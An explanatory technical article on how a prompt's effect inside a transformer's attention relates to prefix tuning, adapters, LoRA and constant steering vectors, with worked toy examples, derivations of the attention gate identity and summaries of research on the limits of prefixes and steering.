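# Formal equivalences between attending to a prompt and changing a transformer's activations or weights

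## What a prompt, a steering vector and a weight update each change

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. People can change a trained model's behavior in three main ways. They can put a *prompt* into its input, which can be an instruction, a few worked examples, or a sequence of trained vectors used in place of words. They can add a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the network's intermediate results while it runs. Or they can change its *weights*, the stored numbers that training produced.

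A prompt, a steering vector and a weight update are different kinds of thing for most purposes. But in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a prompt can affect later words within a run of the network only through a weighted average called attention. Rearranging that average algebraically shows that the prompt's effect on a given word equals the effect of adding a vector or making a small change to a weight matrix. Statements of this sort are called *formal equivalences*. They interest people who steer models because they suggest that a well-chosen vector could replace a prompt. How far that is true depends on which quantities are equal, and for how many words at once.

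### Inside a transformer

The software first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for token $i$ at a given layer is its *hidden state*, also called its activation. The first transformer, a translation model described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had hidden states of 512 numbers. Those in large models can have tens of thousands.

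Each layer has two steps, attention and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). With $h_i$ for the hidden state that enters the layer, they are:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i).$$

Both steps add their output to the old vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector inserted at layer 10 is therefore still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it.

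The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum itself after every step. The now common "pre-norm" design normalises only the copy of the hidden state that goes into attention or the MLP, so the running total stays a plain sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the picture without normalisation as an approximation. That is reasonable for building intuition, but a proof of exact equality has to include normalisation.

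Attention is the only step in which one token's hidden state can affect another's. It consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. In each head, three weight matrices turn hidden states into three kinds of vector: a *query* $q = W_Q h_i$ for the token whose output the head is computing, and a *key* $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a *value* $v_j = W_V h_j$ for every token it can draw on. The head's output is an average of the values:

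$$o(q) = \sum_{j \le i} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The product $q \cdot k_j$ scores how well token $j$ matches the query. The *softmax*, the fraction on the right, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each key has $d_k$ entries. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries grow large, which leaves the softmax with almost no gradient for training.

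The sums stop at $j = i$, so a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction is called the *causal mask*, and the software enforces it by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. The hidden states of a prompt at the front of a text therefore don't depend on the text that follows, so a system can compute the prompt's keys and values once and store them.

Another matrix maps each head's output back to the size of the residual stream. This step is usually described as stacking the outputs of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding up a separate contribution from each head, so it makes sense to study a single head by itself.

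The MLP then treats each token separately, with the same matrices at every position:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function (the original one replaces negative numbers with zero) and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed vectors called biases. The MLP has no access to other tokens. Whatever a prompt does to this step, it does by changing the input $x$, and this is the opening for trading a changed input against a changed $W_1$.

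### What each intervention touches

A prompt leaves every weight unchanged and gives each attention head more keys and values to average over. In the first layer, this is its only effect on later tokens, whose own queries, keys and values stay the same (provided that the tokens keep their position numbers, since many models mix a token's position into its starting vector). From the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the hidden states of later tokens, and therefore the queries, keys and values computed from them. As a result, the *remaining context*, meaning the tokens left when the prompt is removed, generally has different hidden states in these layers with the prompt than without it.

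The extra keys and values can be trained directly instead of computed from words. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes prefix tuning, in which an optimiser trains a few key and value vectors for each layer while the rest of the model stays frozen. A model can also take on new tasks from ordinary prompts made of words. Performing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, without changing the stored weights, is called *in-context learning*.

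A steering vector changes existing hidden states without adding keys or values. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors from pairs of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both prompts, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient, and added the result to the hidden states of a new text. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

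Turner and colleagues added their vectors at only some positions. Many other methods add one vector, at one strength, at every position where they intervene. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) call this constant activation steering in *Steer Like the LLM*. Adding a vector also affects later tokens indirectly, because changing a token's hidden state at layer 10 changes its keys and values at the layers above, which later tokens attend to. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) include this effect by defining the hidden state at each position as what the model computes from the already steered states before it, plus a fixed multiple of the steering vector.

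A weight update changes a matrix, and so acts on every token that passes through that matrix, in every conversation, until someone reverses it. The updates that matter for prompts are small in a particular sense. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. Multiplying one column vector $u$ by one row vector $v^\top$ gives a matrix called an *outer product*, and unless one of them is zero its rank is one, because its output for any input $x$ is $u\,(v \cdot x)$, always a multiple of $u$. Take $u = (2,1)$ and $v = (1,3)$:

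$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,0)$ gives $(2,1)$, the input $(0,1)$ gives $(6,3)$, and the input $(3,-1)$, which is at right angles to $v$, gives $(0,0)$. Adding a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix therefore shifts the output along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input. A steering vector also shifts activations along a single direction, but by the same amount for every input.

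Sums of a few outer products are *low-rank* matrices, which take little memory to store. The fine-tuning method LoRA relies on this by adding the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update takes 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million for an unrestricted update.

Adding a steering vector can be equivalent to updating a model's weights. An MLP ends by adding its bias $b_2$, so adding a vector to every token's hidden state just after the MLP has the same effect as adding that vector to $b_2$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes one well-known steering method as adding a learned bias, although the method does not change the stored parameters. A prompt has no comparably simple translation into a steering vector or a weight update.

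### A toy example with one prompt token

The smallest useful case has one attention head in two dimensions. The prompt is a single token with key $(\ln 3, 0)$ and value $(0,2)$, and the rest of the context is a single token with key $(0,0)$ and value $(1,0)$. Two later tokens, with queries $q = (1,0)$ and $q' = (-1,0)$, attend to both.

For simplicity, the head does not divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$. He and colleagues also drop this factor, and rescaling the keys makes up for it. The example also ignores the attention that a token pays to itself. In a real head, the token's own key and value would count as part of the remaining context. Finally, the example assumes that the context token's key and value are the same with and without the prompt, as they are at a first layer.

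Without the prompt there is only one value to average, so both queries get $(1,0)$. With the prompt, $q$ scores $0$ against the context key and $\ln 3$ against the prompt key. Exponentials turn these into $1$ and $3$, and dividing by their sum gives weights of $1/4$ and $3/4$. The output is

$$\tfrac14(1,0) + \tfrac34(0,2) = (0.25,\ 1.5).$$

For $q'$ the second score is $-\ln 3$, the exponentials are $1$ and $1/3$, and the weights swap places.

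| Query | Weight on context | Weight on prompt | Output without prompt | Output with prompt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = (1,0)$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 1.5) | (−0.75, 1.5) |
| $q' = (-1,0)$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) |

The *shift* in the last column is the attention output with the prompt minus the output without it. The *gate*, written λ, is the weight on the prompt, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two rows. Both shifts point in the same direction, but the first is three times as long as the second.

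### Three strengths of "equivalent"

If we remove the prompt from the toy example and add $(-0.75, 1.5)$ to the head's output for $q$, we get exactly the prompted output. This is a *per-token equivalence*, meaning that the match holds for one token's computation and the next token may need a different vector. In this example, $q'$ does need a different vector, because the same addition gives it an output of $(0.25, 1.5)$, while the prompt would have given $(0.75, 0.5)$.

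A *uniform equivalence* is a match that holds for every token with the same shift or the same weight change. The toy example has one if the prompt's key is $(0,0)$, like the context's. Every query then splits its attention evenly between the context and the prompt, so every prompted output is $(0.5, 1)$, and adding $(-0.5, 1)$ reproduces the prompt's effect for any query. This match requires the prompt's share of the attention to be the same for every token.

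The same distinction applies to weights. For a single token, a rank-one change to the MLP's first matrix can make up for the missing prompt in place of an added vector. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call such a change a *token-patch*. A *fixed patch* must work for every token, which is a much stronger requirement.

Users see only the text, which a model generates one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. The prompted model and the altered one are equivalent over a whole generated text if they give the same next-token probabilities at every step, whatever has come before. A uniform match at one head does not guarantee this, because the prompt also acts through all the other heads and layers. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that steering one token can match an added prompt token at a single head, but it does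 not cover equivalence for the full model. Different hidden states can lead to the same probabilities, so two models can be equivalent in the text they generate without matching internally.

Computing a new patch for every token gives equality over a whole text. The formula for each patch includes the attention output with the prompt in place, so computing the patch still requires running the prompt. This gives a new description of the model but saves no computation.

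Mishra and colleagues prove that even if a steering vector is chosen to make one token's hidden state exactly equal its counterpart under a different prompt, the two hidden states at the next position almost surely differ. "Almost surely" refers to a random draw of the model's initial weights, and the proof assumes a smooth function $f$ in the MLP. The theorem concerns exact equality, so even a difference in the tenth decimal place counts. It rules out reproducing the prompted run exactly with this kind of steering, but it doesn't establish how closely such steering could approximate that run.

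### An identity is not yet a mechanism

These equivalences all establish that two expressions have the same value, but not how the model computes that value. For example, a calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 may have added eight sevens or looked the product up in a table. Knowing that the two methods give the same result doesn't help determine which one its circuit uses.

Dherin and colleagues note that running the model without the prompt but with patched weights is a computation "that is never performed on the hardware"; it only has the same output as the one that is. Their formula also holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot, by itself, be evidence that training taught a model to update itself.

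The hidden state with a prompt always equals the hidden state without it plus the difference between the two. This is true of any system, so it is not a finding about transformers. Heyman and Vandeputte begin from this equation, and their argument becomes informative only when they add the conditions under which the difference acts like a steering vector. It must have the same direction and the same length for all tokens. Either condition can fail in a given model, and one can test both by running the model with and without the prompt and subtracting the hidden states.

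Identities can still be useful. Elhage and colleagues rewrite attention to separate which tokens a head draws on from what it copies from them, though they say the rewritten form would be horribly inefficient to run. By contrast, a claim such as "the model runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt" is about the procedure inside a trained network, and it needs evidence that could have contradicted it.

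## Splitting attention into a prompt part and a context part

In the toy example, the share of attention on the prompt accounted for the whole difference between the two tokens. The same split works for any prompt, context and query, and the proof takes three lines of algebra. He et al. derived it for prefix tuning, but the algebra is the same whether an optimiser trained the prompt's keys and values or a layer computed them from words.

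### The identity, line by line

Fix one head and one query $q$. Let $P$ be the prompt tokens and $C$ the remaining context, including the token whose output the head is computing. Write $w_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j)$ for the weight of token $j$ before normalisation, again without the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, and let $Z_P$ and $Z_C$ be the sums of these weights over the prompt and over the context. With the prompt in place, the head's output is

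$$o = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j v_j + \sum_{j \in P} w_j v_j}{Z_C + Z_P}.$$

Multiply and divide the context sum by $Z_C$ and the prompt sum by $Z_P$:

$$o = \frac{Z_C}{Z_C + Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j v_j}{Z_C} \;+\; \frac{Z_P}{Z_C + Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j \in P} w_j v_j}{Z_P}.$$

The fraction $\sum_C w_j v_j / Z_C$ is what the head would output if it attended to the context alone. Call it $h$ (a head output here, not a hidden state). The matching fraction for the prompt is what the head would output if it attended to the prompt alone, and He and colleagues call it $\Delta h$. So

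$$o = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}.$$

The name $\Delta h$ is slightly misleading, because $\Delta h$ is not the change that the prompt makes. To see the change, rearrange the last line:

$$o = h + \lambda\,(\Delta h - h).$$

The prompt shifts the head's output by $\lambda(\Delta h - h)$. It adds $\lambda\,\Delta h$ and subtracts $\lambda h$, which is a share of the output the head would produce from the context alone.

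In the toy example, $h = (1,0)$ and $\Delta h = (0,2)$, so $\Delta h - h = (-1, 2)$. The query $q$ has $Z_P = 3$ and $Z_C = 1$, so $\lambda = 3/4$ and the shift is $(-0.75, 1.5)$. The query $q'$ has $Z_P = 1/3$ and $Z_C = 1$, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and the shift is $(-0.25, 0.5)$. Both shifts match the earlier table. Their first coordinates are negative because the shift removes part of the context's contribution.

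Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, explain why the split always works. For a fixed query, every set of tokens has a total weight and a weighted sum of values. When we join two sets, both quantities add. The only nonlinear step in attention is the final division of the weighted sum by the total weight. We can therefore split a long prompt again, say into an instruction and some examples, and get a weighted average of three outputs instead of two.

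He et al. write the gate as $\lambda(x)$, a function of the current token's input, and describe $\Delta h$ as independent of the context, but the gate also depends on the context through $Z_C$. If the toy context held $n$ copies of its one token, the gate for $q$ would be $3/(3+n)$, which is 75% for one copy, 23% for ten and about 3% for a hundred. If nothing else changes, a prompt's influence at a head weakens as the text after it grows, whereas a steering vector keeps its size.

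The other point concerns depth. The identity also holds above the first layer, but there $h$ means attention over the context with queries, keys and values that the prompt has already changed. If $h^0$ is the output in a run that never saw the prompt, the full shift is

$$o - h^0 = \lambda(\Delta h - h) + (h - h^0).$$

The term $h - h^0$ is zero at the first layer and generally nonzero at later layers. It contains all of the prompt's effects from earlier layers, and it has no comparably simple formula.

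### Prefix tuning as an adapter

He and colleagues wanted the identity for a practical purpose. By 2021 there were several ways to fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters, and it was unclear how they related. One of them was the *adapter*, a small trained network that sits inside a layer and computes

$$h \leftarrow h + f(h\,W_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

He and colleagues write vectors as rows, so matrices multiply them from the right. $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's bottleneck size, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to full size.

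Prefix tuning turns out to have almost the same form. Let $x$ be the token's input to the attention layer, and let $P_k$ and $P_v$ hold the $l$ trained keys and values as rows. Attention over the prefix alone is $\Delta h = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_q P_k^\top)\,P_v$. Setting $W_1 = W_q P_k^\top$ and $W_2 = P_v$ gives

$$h \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(x W_1)\,W_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the token into $l$ scores, and the softmax, which serves as the nonlinear function, turns the scores into weights. The modification $\Delta h$ is the weighted average of the $l$ vectors stored in $W_2$. These vectors are the same for every token, so the prefix length $l$ limits the rank of the modification, just as $r$ does in an adapter.

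A prefix differs from an adapter mainly in its gate. Each head has its own gate and its own $\Delta h$, so a short prefix can change the attention output in more directions than an adapter of the same size. If hidden states have 1,024 numbers and a layer has 16 heads, each head works in 64 dimensions, and about 64 prefix vectors can cover all directions in every head. An adapter on the whole attention output would need a bottleneck of 1,024 to do the same.

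He and colleagues set out these methods side by side, together with LoRA, the low-rank weight update:

| | Prefix tuning | Adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification $\Delta h$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(xW_qP_k^\top)P_v$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$ | $xW_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$ |
| Computed from | the layer's input (in parallel) | the layer's output (in sequence) | the layer's input (in parallel) |
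| Where it goes | each head's output | attention or MLP output | query and value vectors |
| How it combines | $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda\Delta h$ | $h + \Delta h$ | $h + s\,\Delta h$, with $s$ a constant |

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A constant steering vector would fit into this table as a method whose $\Delta h$ doesn't depend on $x$ or $h$ and is combined by adding a fixed multiple, but all three methods in the table let the modification depend on the token.

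### What He and colleagues found when they swapped the parts

He and colleagues trained several of the hybrids suggested by the table. They used BART and its multilingual version for summarising news articles and for English–Romanian translation, and RoBERTa for two classification tasks. These models date from 2019 and 2020, so the numbers below may not carry over to current systems.

Computing the modification in parallel worked better than computing it in sequence. With 2.4% extra parameters at the MLP, a parallel adapter scored 20.66 on ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in word pairs with a reference summary, against 19.98 for the sequential one. In translation it scored 36.4 BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) against 35.6. The MLP was also generally the better place to intervene when there were parameters to spend. With very few parameters, attention won, provided the modification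 worked head by head:

| Method, about 0.1% of the parameters | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| Parallel adapter on each attention head | 35.3 |
| Prefix tuning, 30 vectors | 35.2 |
| Prefix tuning with the gate removed | 34.9 |
| Parallel adapter on the whole attention output | 33.7 |
| Parallel adapter on the MLP | 33.0 |
| BitFit (trains only the biases) | 26.4 |
| Prompt tuning (trains only input vectors) | 21.0 |

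Full fine-tuning by the same group reached 37.3. Removing the gate, so that the head computes $h + \Delta h$, lowered BLEU by only 0.3. He and colleagues trained this ungated version from scratch, and its $\Delta h$ still varied with the token through the softmax. The result therefore shows that a *trained* modification can do without the gate, but not that one can remove the gate from an existing prompt.

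Of these methods, BitFit is the closest to constant steering, because a bias adds the same vector for every token. It trailed prefix tuning by almost nine points in translation, but the two were nearly level on sentiment classification, at 93.7% for BitFit and 94.0% for a somewhat larger prefix. I think fixed additions can be enough to choose between two labels but fall well short when the output has to follow a source sentence word by word, though the comparison covers only a few tasks.

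The best hybrid combined a prefix of 30 vectors at the attention heads with a scaled parallel adapter at the MLP. It trained 6.7% of the parameters and performed about as well as full fine-tuning (ROUGE-2 of 21.90 against 21.94, and BLEU of 37.5 against 37.3).

Li and Liang, who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), found that performance improved with prefix length up to 200 for summarisation but only up to 10 for turning tables into text, and then fell slightly. He et al. also saw performance level off as the prefix grew.

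### A written prompt as a stored prefix

An ordinary prompt is a special case of a prefix. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting the prompt's keys and values, so a system can compute and store them in advance. If the system then deletes the prompt and loads the stored vectors as a prefix, later tokens attend to the same keys and values at every layer as they would with the prompt present. By induction over the layers, their hidden states are also identical, and so are the next-token probabilities at every later position.

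Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use this construction to rank the methods. Every written prompt corresponds to a *soft prompt*, a sequence of trained vectors at the input, and every soft prompt corresponds to a prefix, so a written prompt cannot do anything that a prefix cannot. The reverse is false in both cases. For example, an optimiser can choose prefix vectors at layer 10 that no input would produce there.

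Li and colleagues give three conditions for an exact match: the prompt must come first, the attention must be causal, and the later tokens must keep the position numbers they had behind the prompt. Position matters because many models use *rotary* embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. On a small three-layer decoder, they found that the prompted and prefixed runs agreed to about $10^{-15}$ with the right position numbers and differed by 1.3 without them. Rotating the stored keys back by the prompt's length also restored the match. The construction fails in models with two or more layers and no causal mask, because the prompt's hidden states then depend on the text that follows.

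This equivalence is exact and holds for every later token with one stored object, which no steering vector offers. However, that object is a set of keys and values, and each new query produces its own shift from them. The set is also much larger than a steering vector. In a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, where every head has its own keys and values, each prompt token adds 262,144 numbers to it. A 100-token prompt therefore requires about 26 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

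### What a prefix cannot do at one head

The identity implies that a prompt cannot change the order or ratios of a token's attention weights on the context. Adding a prompt increases the denominator of each of these weights and leaves the numerator alone. If the weights on three context tokens were 60%, 30% and 10%, and half the attention now goes to the prompt, they become 30%, 15% and 5%. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, if *tomato* attends most to *salad*, no prefix can change that. Changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alters the attention scores, so it can change the order and ratios.

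With a single prefix vector, $\Delta h$ is one fixed vector, the prefix's value, so for every query the output lies on the straight line between $h$ and that vector. Both outputs in the toy example, $(0.25, 1.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.5)$, lie on the line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$. The contribution of a prefix of $l$ vectors can vary more, since it can be any weighted average of $l$ values. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used this extra variation, because the distribution of attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. They suggest that each prefix vector has to both attract attention through its key and set the direction through its value, and that these goals compete.

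That finding suggests that a vector could replace a prefix, because it implies that $\Delta h$ is nearly constant. The shift still varies because $h$ changes from token to token.

To demonstrate this limit, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with one attention head to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning succeeded, but prefix tuning produced unsorted output, and the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They report that having few trainable parameters was not the only cause, since fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough for a model to learn a new task that it can't learn through a prefix. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but may not be enough for a model to learn a task that needs new attention patterns.

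### Do the limits carry over to deep models?

The proof covers one layer with its inputs held fixed. In a deep model, a prefix at layer 1 also changes the inputs to layer 2, so the ranking of context tokens by attention can change there. Li and colleagues therefore state that the attention ratios match the original model's only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. Above it, they match only what the layer would produce from the same inputs without a prefix.

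Petrov and colleagues also proved two results that point the other way. For suitably chosen weights, a single trained input vector can make a transformer produce *any* sequence of a given length, or carry out any mapping from one input token to one output token. The proof builds a model that reads its answers from a lookup table encoded in the vector, so it shows that a prompt can carry a great deal of information but gives little evidence about what a given pretrained model will do with it. In 2024 the same three researchers published *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. A universal approximator is a system that can approximate any function in some broad class as closely as desired.

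These results are compatible with the fixed ratios. With many prefix vectors, $\Delta h = \mathrm{softmax}(xW_1)W_2$ can be a very flexible function of the token, even though the order of the head's attention over the context never changes. Later papers have studied both the power and the limits of prompting. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) cites one on the Turing completeness of prompting and another on the memory limitations of prompt tuning. Petrov and colleagues also changed how they described prefix tuning in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in an abstract for a 2023 workshop to "potentially less expressive" in the version published at a conference in 2024.

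Another argument for a limit doesn't rely on attention. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor that starts from the distribution of its training tasks and updates on what it reads, including the prompt. From this they derive criteria for which target tasks an optimal prompt can reach, and they find limitations that only changing the weights can overcome. They ran experiments on transformers and on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one step at a time. If the Bayesian account is right, the limits of prompting come at least partly from what the model learned in training, and better prefix vectors would not remove them.

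### Taking the prefix out of the softmax

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention ratios explain why prefix tuning performs poorly on modern language models. In their experiments, prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large models, but the models still performed poorly. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about single layers, but it is evidence against using the theorem to explain the poor performance.

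Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the gate $\lambda$ instead. Because the prefix and the input share one softmax, more attention to one means less to the other. A long prefix in front of a short input makes $\lambda$ large, so the head pays little attention to the input. A short prefix in front of a long input makes $\lambda$ small, so the prefix has little effect. For example, if prefix and input tokens attract equal weight, 20 prefix vectors in front of 2,000 tokens get about 1% of the attention. (The formula they print for the prefix's share omits the input from the denominator, which would make the share always 1. Their argument needs the full denominator, as in He and colleagues.) An optimiser can compensate by training prefix keys that attract more attention, but the same keys then have to work for both short and long inputs.

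Their remedy has several steps. They replace the gate by a constant, so that the prefix's share no longer depends on the length of the input. They approximate the exponential score $\exp(q \cdot k)$ by a product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to the query and the key separately. The sum over prefix tokens then collapses into one matrix, which they make directly trainable and call $M$. Finally they drop the normalisation and absorb the constant into the trained weights, which leaves

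$$o = h + \phi(q)^\top M.$$

The prefix no longer takes attention away from the context. In tests with few training examples, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 29.4 percentage points over prefix tuning and 8.1 over LoRA across six settings. However, the method both moves the prefix out of the softmax and replaces a handful of keys and values with a freely trained matrix, so the gain over prefix tuning could come from either change.

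LLaMA-Adapter, a 2023 method that Li and colleagues analyse, separates the prompt from the context with less redesign. It computes attention over the prompt with a separate softmax, multiplies the result by a trained gate that starts at zero, and adds it to $h$. The attention weights on the context stay unchanged, and training starts from the unmodified model. Neither LLaMA-Adapter nor PrefixMemory-Tuning is a rewriting of a prompt, because a written prompt always competes for attention with the text after it. Adding a term to $h$ without that competition gives a different family of functions.

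### When a prefixed head is affine

Li and colleagues determine whether a single head's weights could absorb a prefix, so that the prefix could be deleted without changing anything. Their atlas is a technical report from October 2026, written with the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and not peer-reviewed. They had other model instances referee its 41 numbered results, and 27 of the results needed repairs, including the theorem on prefixes. The parts used here are short enough to check by hand.

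In the simplest context, a token attends only to itself. Without a prefix, it gives itself all the attention, so whatever the head's weights are, the output is an *affine* function of its hidden state $x$, meaning a matrix times $x$, plus possibly a fixed vector. With a prefix, the output is $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda\Delta h$, where $\lambda$ changes with $x$. Multiplying an affine function by a weight that varies with $x$ generally gives a function that is not affine, so no choice of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and output matrix can reproduce it.

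The exceptions are degenerate heads. If a head has no biases, every prefix leaves its output affine only if the output matrix is zero, so that the head contributes nothing, or if $W_Q$ is zero. When $W_Q$ is zero, all queries are the same, all scores are zero, and the gate is the prefix's share of the tokens. The output is then $(1-\lambda)h$ plus a fixed vector, so shrinking $W_V$ and adding a bias gives the same result. Even in this case, adding a fixed vector isn't enough, because the prefix still scales down what the head reads from the context. In the toy example with the prompt's key at $(0,0)$, adding a fixed vector was enough only because the context had a single value, which made $h$ the same for every query.

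Li and colleagues also show that every prefix changes the head's output for some input, as long as the head's values reach its output at all. Exponentials are always positive, so $\lambda$ is never zero, and the output can stay the same only if $\Delta h$ and $h$ have the same effect on it. This can't hold for every input, because $\Delta h$ is an average of a fixed set of values and stays bounded, while $h$ grows with $x$.

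These results assume the standard attention formula. Some implementations give each head a learned extra key and value, and such a head could absorb a one-token prefix into its own parameters. The results also apply only to individual heads. Li and colleagues leave open whether the weights of a whole network, with all its layers available to compensate, could absorb a prefix exactly.

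## How the shift varies between tokens while a steering vector does not

At a single head, a prompt shifts a token's output by $\lambda(\Delta h - h)$. A steering vector $s$ adds the same thing everywhere. The two agree on a whole text only if

$$\lambda_i\,(\Delta h_i - h_i) = s \quad \text{for every token } i.$$

The shift is the same for every token if the gate $\lambda$, the read-out $\Delta h$ from the prompt, and the output $h$ from the context alone are all the same for every token. If one of these varies, the shift stays constant only if another varies by exactly the amount that cancels the change, and nothing in a transformer ensures this.

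The condition on $h$ is the hardest to meet, because attention is meant to give different tokens different outputs. Suppose the gate is always 1/2 and the prompt has a single value, $(0,2)$. The prompt then shifts a token's output by $(-0.5, 1)$ if attention to its context alone gives $(1,0)$, but doesn't shift it if that attention gives $(0,2)$. A steering vector would shift both tokens equally.

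In the toy example, $h$ and $\Delta h$ are fixed and only the gate varies. The prompt shifts $q$ by $(-0.75, 1.5)$ and $q'$ by $(-0.25, 0.5)$. The constant vector with the smallest total squared error is their average, $(-0.5, 1.0)$. Its error is the same distance for both, but that distance is 33% of the length of the first shift and 100% of the length of the second. For $q'$, then, the average is no closer to the prompt's effect than leaving the head unchanged. The shorter vector $(-0.3, 0.6)$ reduces the error on $q'$ to 20% but raises the error on $q$ to 60%.

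With a longer prompt the direction can change too. Add a second prompt token with key $(0, \ln 3)$ and value $(2,0)$, and compare the queries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$:

| Query | Weight on context | Weight on first prompt token | Weight on second prompt token | $\Delta h$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.4, 1.2) |
| (0, 1) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |

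Both queries have a gate of 4/5, but they retrieve different information from the prompt, and their shifts are 63° apart. The best constant vector, $(0, 0.8)$, gives errors of 45% and 100%. If each token can have its own multiple of one shared direction, the best direction still leaves errors of 9% and 85%.

### What changes the gate

Dividing the top and bottom of $\lambda = Z_P/(Z_P + Z_C)$ by $Z_P$ gives

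$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln Z_P - \ln Z_C)}},$$

so the gate is a logistic function of $\ln Z_P - \ln Z_C$. With one prompt token, $\ln Z_P$ is just $q \cdot k$, the match between the query and the prompt's key. The gate is most sensitive when it is near one half. There, raising the match by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, takes it from 50% to 75%.

The shift also depends on a token's distance from the prompt. With rotary position embeddings, the score of a matching query and key in two dimensions rises and falls like a cosine as the tokens move apart. Suppose a query and a prompt key score 2 at the same position and rotate apart by 0.1 radians per token of distance, while the toy context token's zero key always scores 0. The gate is then 75% at a distance of 10 tokens and 30% at 20, even though the query before rotation is the same. Real heads add dozens of these two-dimensional scores, which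 rotate at different speeds, so the effect is less regular. The values do not rotate, so position affects $\Delta h$ only through the attention weights.

The gate also tends to fall as the text gets longer. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, puts a bound on this. If the highest and lowest scores that a query gives differ by at most $D$, then no token can get more than $e^{D}/n$ of the attention over $n$ tokens. A prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $i$ others therefore gets at most

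$$\lambda \le \frac{P\,e^{D}}{P+i}.$$

When attention is uniform, $D = 0$ and the bound is exact. For trained models the bound holds but is useless at ordinary lengths. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, Xiang measured a median $D$ of 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, which makes $e^D$ more than ten million.

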